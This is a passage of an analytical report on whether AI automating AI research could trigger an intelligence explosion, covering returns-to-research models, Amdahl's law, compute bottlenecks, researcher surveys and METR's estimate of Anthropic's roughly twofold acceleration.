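When r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and all the doublings together take about 20 months, after which efficiency would be infinite. When r is 1.2, this takes 55 months. Nobody expects infinite efficiency, so something outside the model must slow the loop by then at the latest.

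The paths separate slowly. After one year, software is nearly six times as efficient as at the start if r is 2, four times if r is 1, and about 3.4 times if r is 0.7. An intelligence service with only rough estimates of a rival's progress would struggle to tell from the first year whether the loop was speeding up or slowing down.

Setting λ at 1 also exaggerates both the acceleration and the slowdown. With λ at one third, an r of 2 shortens each doubling by only 11 per cent, and an r of 0.7 lengthens it by only 10 per cent. If extra researchers add little, gaining them through better software doesn't speed the project up much, and the loop stays closer to its starting pace.

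### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r from historical data by comparing the growth of software efficiency in a field with the growth of the research effort behind it. They can do this before AI takes over the research if they assume that ideas will get harder to find at the same rate for AI researchers as for human ones.

The best data come from computer chess. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses the records of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine. Stockfish's developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds, and Epoch AI converted these gains into the amount of extra computing power that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A conventional 95 per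 cent interval would run from about 0.54 to 1.12, so the most likely value is just below the threshold of 1, but a value above it remains possible.

Epoch AI also examined computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), and programs for solving two kinds of mathematical problem. For each field it had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the people publishing in it, so it started with a broad range of possible values and adjusted that range using a single data point. The central estimates are 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for solvers of logical satisfiability problems. All four are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The 5th to 95th percentile range for computer vision, for example, is 0.8 to 2.4.

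Some of these figures do not measure exactly what the model requires. The loop depends on how much compute a developer needs to run AI researchers, but the computer vision estimate measures the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much data a system needs. The chess engine that Epoch AI studied didn't use deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, but Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because its data are the best. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision more relevant to frontier AI, though that estimate is based on much less data.

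Eth and Davidson's own best guess of r for AI software is higher, at about 1 to 4, though they are highly uncertain. They reason that improvements made after a model's main training, such as better scaffolding, multiply the gains from better training and might double r. New capabilities that efficiency figures leave out might double it again. They also considered algorithms of all kinds, where the typical algorithm for large problems became 28 per cent more efficient each year. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson warn readers to treat that figure with particular caution.

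Much of the case for an r well above 1 therefore depends on the two adjustments. They are reasonable in principle, since chatbots and coding agents owe much to work done after the main training. But that work also took effort, and if the effort has grown faster than the count of published authors suggests, the true r is lower. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill think both sides of the calculation are weak. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they find that accounting for the chips that experiments need cuts the effective return about threefold, to below 1. They propose settling the matter with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

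Estimates of r outside AI software vary even more. For the American economy as a whole, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. At 0.25, with λ at 1, each doubling would take eight times as long as the last. For computer hardware, Davidson has estimated an r of about 7 over its history and about 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022, though these may be too high because mass production also lowered prices. The r for AI software could plausibly lie almost anywhere between these extremes. The estimates for software make acceleration a serious possibility, but not the default outcome.

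### What the 2026 models add

Cunningham and colleagues question the standard model's simplifying assumption that doubling software efficiency automatically doubles research effort. Tom Cunningham is an economist at METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of frontier AI. He and his colleagues examine when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more human labour or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. The strength of the feedback loop is the product of three responses: how much software efficiency rises with research effort, how much AI capability rises with software efficiency, and how much research effort rises with AI capability. If the product exceeds 1, the acceleration sustains itself. One weak response can therefore stop it even if the other two are strong.

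To estimate the first response, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both roughly tripled each year over the period studied, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point. A rough calculation from Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives about 9 per cent per point since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the employees overestimated the benefit, which would make the true figure lower. They conclude that the acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining, but that the loop appears to be getting stronger.

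The gap between 15 and 9 per cent depends too heavily on disputed inputs for a government to judge from it whether a rival's loop has become self-sustaining. The same paper lists a newer estimate from Epoch AI that software efficiency improves tenfold a year once every stage of development is included. If that figure replaced the tripling and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already have crossed it. Other evidence would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would imply a lower return on that effort and a higher threshold. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, describe its numerical estimates as very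 loose and a first draft. They regard the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

The paper also explains how a loop could pass the threshold and then fall back. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI is good at improving only the second. If AI makes the second process 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Progress is rapid at first, but overall efficiency cannot double until someone also improves the first process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Progress is likely to be uneven in this way because some improvements are much easier to test than others. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) expect AI agents to do well at refining prompts and scaffolding, where cheap trials quickly show what works. Agents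 may do worse at pretraining, the long first stage of training, because it is expensive to find out whether a change will work at full scale.

A loop could accelerate without producing much that a rival has to fear. AI might become extraordinarily good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while improving slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than acceleration across all abilities. They add that narrow progress might still spread to other abilities, for example if a narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

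In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examines another shortcut. The standard equation lets every improvement feed back immediately, whereas a real developer has to design, train and test a successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time". Suppose ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its own ability. The next four generations then have abilities of 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. If each generation takes three months, the fourth arrives after a year. In the continuous version of the same rule, ability becomes infinite at the end of the first three months, when the step-by-step version has only doubled.

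Growth in steps can still be explosive, but Ord proves that it cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time each step takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He considers this highly unlikely. An AI can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but scaffolding is a small part of what makes a good researcher. Better pretraining takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades.

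Ord finds it plausible that progress would start at a steady percentage rate set by human researchers, then accelerate as AI shortens the generation time towards machine speed. Once the generation time can fall no further, progress would continue at a new, much faster steady rate until it approaches a limit set by hardware, methods or data. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the combined exponent 1 + λ − β, so his values can't be compared directly with the estimates above.) This account weakens the most extreme forecasts of an intelligence explosion but barely weakens the argument for deterrence, because a rival could overtake a state during the fast steady phase without progress becoming infinite. It also suggests that governments would benefit from tracking generation times, which Ord proposes requiring frontier developers to report.

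In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences models the loop much as epidemiologists model an infection, which spreads if each case causes more than one new case. His reproduction number for an improvement in AI research is the boost it could give to later research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. For example, if an improvement could raise later productivity by 3 per cent, half of this survives, and the next advance has become 1 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 1.5. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

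In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress but leaves the reproduction number unchanged. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that AI is amplifying itself, and a project can pass the threshold of 1 before any acceleration is visible. The threshold doesn't correspond to a particular level of capability, which supports the proponents' preference for watching the research process over testing models. But it doesn't correspond to full automation either. If people check AI's ideas efficiently, a project can keep most of the boost from AI with humans still involved, and the reproduction number can exceed 1 before a recursion in the proponents' sense has begun.

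Burtsev's model also allows for several developers who learn from one another. If two laboratories each had a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements and gained another 0.5 from each other's, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would reach 1.1. If they were in different countries, a state looking for a single project that had started the runaway loop would not find one.

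### Why a fading loop may be enough

All of these models allow a loop to speed up progress greatly for a while and then weaken. It may weaken because the return to research is below 1 from the start, or because ideas become harder to find as the project exhausts its current methods. Whether the loop eventually fades matters a great deal for predicting the distant future, but a state worried about the next two years has less reason to care. *Superintelligence Strategy* requires only that a recursion improve AI fast enough to outpace rivals.

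A fading loop can still be dangerous because replacing people with a huge AI workforce speeds up research at once, before the feedback has had time to matter. Eth and Davidson suppose that this first jump shortens the doubling time of AI software to one month. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although the loop is fading, these five doublings improve software about thirtyfold in less than a year.

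Eth and Davidson estimate that growth in computing power and software together was already improving frontier AI about 64-fold a year, so a thirtyfold gain from software alone is in the same rough range. It would be more worrying mainly because the AI would be far more capable to begin with. In their more extreme case, the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. The first year then brings about five years of progress at the earlier pace, the second about one and a half, and the third about one. They think a fading loop is very unlikely to go extraordinarily faster than that over a full year.

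In the same calculation, the proponents' tenfold speedup would cut a six-month doubling time to 18 days. With r at 0.7 and λ at one third, as their illustration implies, software would double about 11 times in the first year, equal to between five and six years of software progress at the earlier pace. With λ at 1, it would double seven times, equal to three and a half years. A full decade of progress in one year requires r to be at least 1, so their phrase about condensing a decade into a year is too strong for a loop that fades. But a gain of three to six years would still far exceed the few months that separate leading developers today, at least until a rival began its own recursion.

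In the first year, then, the initial jump in speed matters more than the return to research, r. If automation doubled the pace, with r at 0.7 and λ at one third, the first year would bring about 21 months of software progress. Raising r to 2 would increase this only to about two and a half years, less than half of what the tenfold jump produces with a feedback loop that fades. Most of the mathematical attention has gone to r, but a state deciding whether to threaten sabotage first needs to know how much faster research would go once it no longer needed people.

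## Why full automation is treated as different from a partial speedup

How much faster AI research would go without people depends on how much of the total time their work takes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can now do half of the work 100 times faster. That half takes half a day, but people still need 50 days for the rest, so the project finishes in 50.5 days, about twice as fast. Making the AI a million times faster would save less than another half day.

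Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it can run on many processors at once. If AI does a share f of the work s times faster, and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As the AI gets faster, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − f).

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 10,000 times faster | Ceiling |
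|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | none |

*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes recursion, in which AI research is fully automated, from AI-assisted research. The best justification for this distinction is probably a calculation that the paper doesn't give. If people still do a tenth of the work, increasing the AI's speed from 100 to 10,000 times human speed raises the overall speedup only from about 9 times to 10 times, so better AI barely speeds up further research. If people do none of the work, the same improvement makes research 100 times faster, which helps produce the next improvement sooner.

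Judgement is the work most likely to stay with people. Anthropic's examples are choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck if its Claude models write code faster than people can check it. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball adds office politics, because somebody has to decide which research directions get chips as long as they are scarce. He says laboratories settle this through bureaucracy and persuasion, which seem much harder to automate than coding.

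Some of this work may grow with the project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a set of small decisions, some of them too novel for the AI to make from what it already knows. People have to make those decisions, and specifying the work, checking it and correcting errors take more effort as the task gets larger. If AI produces ten times as many experiments and a fixed fraction of them needs a human decision, people face ten times as many decisions.

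### Research labour that does not depend on hiring

Full automation also changes where researchers come from. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the total research labour of a company, once AI can fully replace a human researcher, as

L = H + AK/c

H is the number of human researchers, K the computing power available for running AI, A the efficiency of the software, and c the computing power that one AI researcher needed at the start. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and can run 100,000 AI researchers of equal ability. Doubling the human staff would raise the total from 101,000 to 102,000, while doubling either the computing power or the software's efficiency would raise it to 201,000.

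Under partial automation, extra copies of an AI can only do more of the tasks the original already does. The formula applies only when a copy can replace a whole researcher. Each copy also starts with everything the original knows, whereas a new human researcher needs years of education and then months to learn how the company works.

The advantage over hiring is smaller at first than this suggests, because AI companies have been hiring extremely fast. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group, estimates that research staff has recently grown about 2.4-fold a year. His central estimate is that AI efficiency on a fixed set of tasks improves 2.5-fold a year, so better software alone would initially expand an AI workforce only about as fast as companies have been adding people. Growth in chips makes a larger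 difference. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of about 3.3-fold a year for the total stock of AI chips, and the two rates together imply an AI workforce that grows roughly eightfold a year. No company could hire at that pace for long, since even the present 2.4-fold growth would turn 1,000 researchers into about 80,000 in five years.

### How different is 99 per cent from 100?

Amdahl's law implies that full automation has a higher limit on the speedup than partial automation, but it doesn't imply a sudden jump when a project becomes fully automated. An AI that works ten times as fast as people gives a speedup of 9.2 times when it does 99 per cent of the work and 10 times when it does all of it. The gap becomes large only when the AI is far more than ten times as fast as people.

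The tenfold speedup in *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't require full automation either. If people keep 5 per cent of the work and AI does the other 95 per cent 19 times faster, the project as a whole goes ten times faster. This is a problem for placing the trigger at full autonomy, because a project that still needed its human staff every day could reach the speed that makes a recursion alarming. It could not go beyond a factor of 20 without reducing the human share.

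The simple formula may even understate what partial automation can do, because it assumes that people and machines take turns. In Tadepalli's model they work at the same time. If AI supplies 99 times as much labour as the human staff and can do 99 per cent of the tasks, the people all move to the remaining 1 per cent, and each of those tasks gets 100 times as much labour as before. The AI labour, spread over the other 99 per cent, also gives each task 100 times as much. Neither group has to wait for the other, so total research effort is 100 times what it was, the same as under full automation. If the AI workforce then grew to 9,999 times the human one, human labour would become a bottleneck again unless AI could do 99.99 per cent of the tasks.

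Amdahl's law also assumes that doing more of one task cannot make up for doing less of another, but a laboratory might, for instance, run more trials to compensate for hurried human judgement. Tadepalli measures this flexibility with σ (sigma), which is 0 when no task can make up for another. The limit set by human work is then Amdahl's 1/(1 − f), but it is far higher at his central value of 0.61. At that value, if AI did 90 per cent of the tasks and supplied 99 times the labour of the human staff, research effort would rise 68-fold, compared with 10-fold if σ were 0 and 100-fold under full automation. A laboratory that was nine-tenths automated could therefore have most of the benefit of full automation or only a tenth of it, depending on σ, which nobody has measured well. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of how AI might affect the whole economy, and his range runs from 0 to 0.83.

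The share of work that AI does can grow over time. In Tadepalli's model, AI never does all of the work, but progress can still accelerate without limit if the human share shrinks fast enough. He measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates that each doubling of this length lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. A human share of 10 per cent would fall to 4 per cent after one doubling and 1.6 per cent after two. Even with σ at 0, the maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 25 times and then to about 62 times.

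This estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder, which is questionable for research. Deciding which of two projects to fund may take an afternoon and still be the last task a laboratory hands over to AI. Anthropic thinks the conclusion holds even if AI never learns to make such decisions well. If setting directions is only a single-digit percentage of the work and people spend most of their time on it, each person can direct far more research than before, and progress still compounds.

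For an acceleration to sustain itself, the human share of the work has to shrink and AI has to need less computing power to run. Without these efficiency gains, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks and the number of AI researchers stays the same. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the published evidence and found that both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. In 37 per cent, AI took over tasks fast enough but did not become efficient fast enough, while only 7 per cent had the opposite problem. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion. But the result does suggest that if the acceleration fails to sustain itself, the main reason will probably be slow efficiency gains rather than the remaining need for people.

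### Scarce chips for experiments

Fully automated research would still need experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released product. If the chips used for experiments are already busy, a thousand times as many researchers may just wait longer to use them.

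How much this matters depends on whether researchers and chips are substitutes or complements. Taxis and drivers are complements: a company with 100 taxis gains nothing from hiring its thousandth driver. If researchers and chips were like that, having a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips would not increase research effort. If they are substitutes, researchers can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If researchers and chips start out equally important and the elasticity is 2.58, the same thousandfold increase in researchers raises research effort about 330-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort less than doubles, however many researchers are added.

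Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over this period. If companies respond to this by buying much more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably substitutes. This approach gives an elasticity of 2.58.

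Their second approach counts experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than raw computing power. As frontier models grow, each such experiment needs more chips, and its price has risen faster than salaries. Measured this way, the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers seem to add little without more experiments, just as extra taxis add little without more drivers. Better software doesn't relieve the shortage of experiments, because it raises the effective size of the frontier model and of the experiments in the same proportion.

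If the second estimate is right, full automation means that progress is limited by chips instead of people. Whitfill and Wu show that explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, so much easier that human researchers alone could have produced an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of how much computing power went to experiments. They assumed that it was always one third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments were nine times as large as final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research, and using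 the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if it changed a lot over the decade, their second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

People who doubt that chips will be a severe bottleneck usually argue that automated researchers would use them more efficiently, for example by testing ideas on much smaller models. If results from a model that needs a thousandth of the frontier's computing power reliably carry over to the largest models, a company can run 1,000 informative experiments in place of one full-size experiment. This is a large gain, but Whitfill and Wu point out that human researchers already extrapolate this way. Extrapolating from small experiments would affect whether an intelligence explosion can happen only if AI kept getting better at it. Automated researchers could also choose experiments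 more carefully and stop failing ones early.

An online essay, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compares an ordinary AI company with two imaginary variants. One has much slower researchers. The other is fully automated and has computing power equivalent to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips. It uses a fifth of that to run 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human researchers and 50 times as fast. Most readers would expect the slow company to fall far behind the ordinary one, even with the same computing power. This suggests that adding research labour should speed up progress considerably, and the essay's guess is that the automated company would progress about 20 times as fast as the ordinary one.

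The comparison gives some reason to doubt that only chips matter, but it doesn't establish the factor of 20. Reducing one input can slow research even if increasing it wouldn't speed research up, because other inputs may be the bottleneck. The guess is modest in one respect, since 200,000 researchers at 50 times human speed amount to ten million ordinary ones, and a factor of 20 therefore leaves room for a great deal of waste.

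Commenters on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* disagreed about the same issue that divides Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. One expected useful experiments to need more computing power as frontier training runs get larger. Another saw no reason why the relevant scale should keep increasing, since the goal is to find the improvements that lead to a particular milestone, such as automated research itself. If the second commenter is right, more efficient software reduces the computing power each useful experiment needs, so computing power limits progress less as the feedback loop continues.

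### Steps that have to wait for other steps

More chips let a project run more experiments side by side, but they can't make a later step finish before an earlier one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that builds robots. However many of today's engineers joined its staff, its productivity would not double in the next ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, make the changes, test them and probably go through several rounds of this. (Phil Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI.)

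The same is true of training a model, because some of its calculations need the results of earlier ones. A company could not skip the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that just storing every version of a 10-trillion-parameter model, even with only two settings per parameter, would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

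Amdahl's law therefore still applies when no people are left in the process, but unavoidable waiting, rather than human work, limits the speedup. Suppose a company takes six months to develop each new model, and two of those months go on a training run that it cannot shorten. Even if AI researchers did everything else instantly, the company would produce new models only three times as often. To produce them ten times as often, it would have to cut the waiting to about 18 days, for instance by using faster chips or settling for smaller training runs. It could also make each new model a bigger improvement on the last, so slow cycles do not strictly rule out a tenfold rise in the pace of progress.

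The length of a cycle also limits how quickly feedback can build up. In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number measures how much each improvement contributes to the next round. The effect of an improvement can grow by at most this factor in each cycle, however much research effort is added. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year of six-month cycles, or about 130-fold in a year of one-month cycles.

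AI researchers also have to divide up their work and combine what they find. At any moment there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use productively, and Trammell calls the means of raising that limit "parallelization technology". Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is an early example. What happens after full automation then depends on how fast this technology improves:

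- If it keeps up with the growth in AI researchers, the standard models of the loop are unaffected.
- If it lags behind the AI workforce but improves faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only more slowly.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell doesn't think these limits will necessarily prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. He expects automation to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, because copies of an AI are easier to coordinate than people. Individual AI researchers could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding more researchers. But copies of a model currently tend to make the same mistakes, and this lack of variety could slow research, just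 as a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Researchers have hardly studied how binding these limits are. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

### Where researchers disagree

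In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a closed day-and-a-half workshop on these questions with participants from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. The report by Toner and colleagues, published in January 2026, describes two main camps. One expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation and then to AI far beyond human ability. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people at some key tasks.

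The participants often misunderstood each other because they pictured automation differently. In the "explosion" picture, AI takes over more and more of the work, research becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive, and the faster progress soon removes any remaining bottlenecks. In the "fizzle" picture, automation also spreads, but discoveries become too hard to make and capabilities level off. In the Amdahl's law picture, AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still devise new research programmes, which keeps progress manageable. In the "expanding pie" picture, research may go very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. The explosion and fizzle pictures differ over the returns to research, while Amdahl's law and the expanding pie both imply that people remain necessary, so full automation might never arrive.

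Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because sceptics and optimists can each explain away evidence that seems to favour the other side. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists blamed the software connecting the model to the computer. When AI takes over more tasks, optimists expect this to speed up the automation of the rest. Sceptics reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress only brings AI to the next obstacle sooner. Even so, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one.

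*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), an interview study conducted soon afterwards, found a similar division and linked it to where people work. The interviewers spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers had invited 182 people, whom they found through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations, and those who took part may well have been unusually interested in the subject. The numbers are therefore weak evidence about AI researchers in general, but the reasons people gave are still useful.

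Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One researcher at a frontier company called human time a "massive binding constraint" that "will drop out" once models can judge their own answers well enough. A professor predicted that when people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Companies have a reason to remove them because, under Amdahl's law, cutting the human share of the work from 2 per cent to 1 per cent doubles the maximum speedup.

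Participants named computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be the harder part. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate any number of ideas. These opinions predate the models of 2026, and Anthropic reported in June that Claude was getting better at choosing what to try next.

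Not everyone at frontier companies believed in a sharp threshold. One research scientist there objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement, in which it is absent today and one day suddenly starts working, and expected a much more gradual change.

Field and colleagues also found hints that views differ between countries. Participants who knew the Chinese research community said that many people in it were sceptical about intelligence explosions, and a professor from China described the country's AI companies as mainly interested in profitable applications. This evidence is thin, more than a year old, and about researchers and companies rather than the Chinese government. But a threat to respond to full automation works best if both sides regard full automation as a threshold. A government that expected nothing special to happen at that point might not understand why its rival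 was prepared to attack over it.

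## How much AI already speeds up AI research

By October 2026, at least one frontier company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier, and AI was probably the main reason. No frontier company is known to do its research without people. The most direct evidence of the speedup comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records.

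### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI inside Anthropic, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

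The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into a single score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval leaves out a good deal of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those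 of other companies.

Most of the team estimated a speedup of about 2x, based partly on evidence other than benchmarks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where a computer or an examiner can grade the answer.

Some of the data came from models that Anthropic has never released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. An observer who saw only the public models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and had otherwise continued at its old rate.

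Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, both of which a model of the feedback loop needs. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one, but readers have to trust METR on that.

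METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speedup, while other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If the guess is right, AI adds about 0.7 of a month to the progress Anthropic makes each month, and everything else adds about 0.2. Anthropic's employees disagreed on AI's share, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

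METR also concluded that AI working without people could not yet make major contributions to the core of model training, but some researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon. For now, the speedup comes mainly from people who use AI to do more. One of them told METR that their team used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tries far more ideas.

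### Other explanations for the faster pace

A company can double its pace of progress without any feedback loop if it adopts a good method late. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, thinks this may have happened at Anthropic. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that change, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to cause it. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in 2024, but their growth rate roughly doubled in late 2025.

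On this account, each company sped up once, when it adopted reasoning training, and the frontier as a whole has not sped up twice. A one-time gain from a new training method would give no reason to expect further acceleration. METR still attributed most of the current speedup to AI after seeing internal evidence, which counts against this explanation, but it could not publish its reasons. Further data should help, because Anthropic's progress should continue at its new, steady rate if reasoning training arrived late there, but keep getting faster if a feedback loop is strengthening.

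Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of partial automation appeared earlier, accepts that AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive but thinks METR gives it too much of the credit. A company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

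(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

In this model, tripling the pace of software progress with extra labour alone would take about 7.4 times as much labour. If research compute grows along with labour, three times as much of each is enough. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for such growth brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50 per cent. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because compute for experiments can grow faster than compute for final training runs.

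The disagreement is partly about whether to attribute the acceleration to AI or to the extra chips. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was the original cause. But the chips were also necessary, so a government that restricted them would slow the acceleration. For this reason, Tadepalli favours rules that limit the computing power companies use for research.

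### How much faster the researchers work

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a company whose models improve twice as fast must have made its researchers considerably more than twice as fast.

Better models come from better software and from more computing power for training. If each supplied half of past progress and only software speeds up, software progress has to triple for the total to double. If software supplied two-thirds, its progress has to be two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

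Software progress in turn depends on both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress, which gives a factor of four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now has to be giving Anthropic's researchers a tenfold boost, as if each of them lived through ten days for every day that passes outside.

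Much of this depends on whether Anthropic also stepped up its experiments. If Tadepalli is right that it did, the boost to labour needed is much smaller. But if the tenfold figure is right, Amdahl's law implies that people do at most a tenth of the research work, which would mean partial automation has already gone very far.

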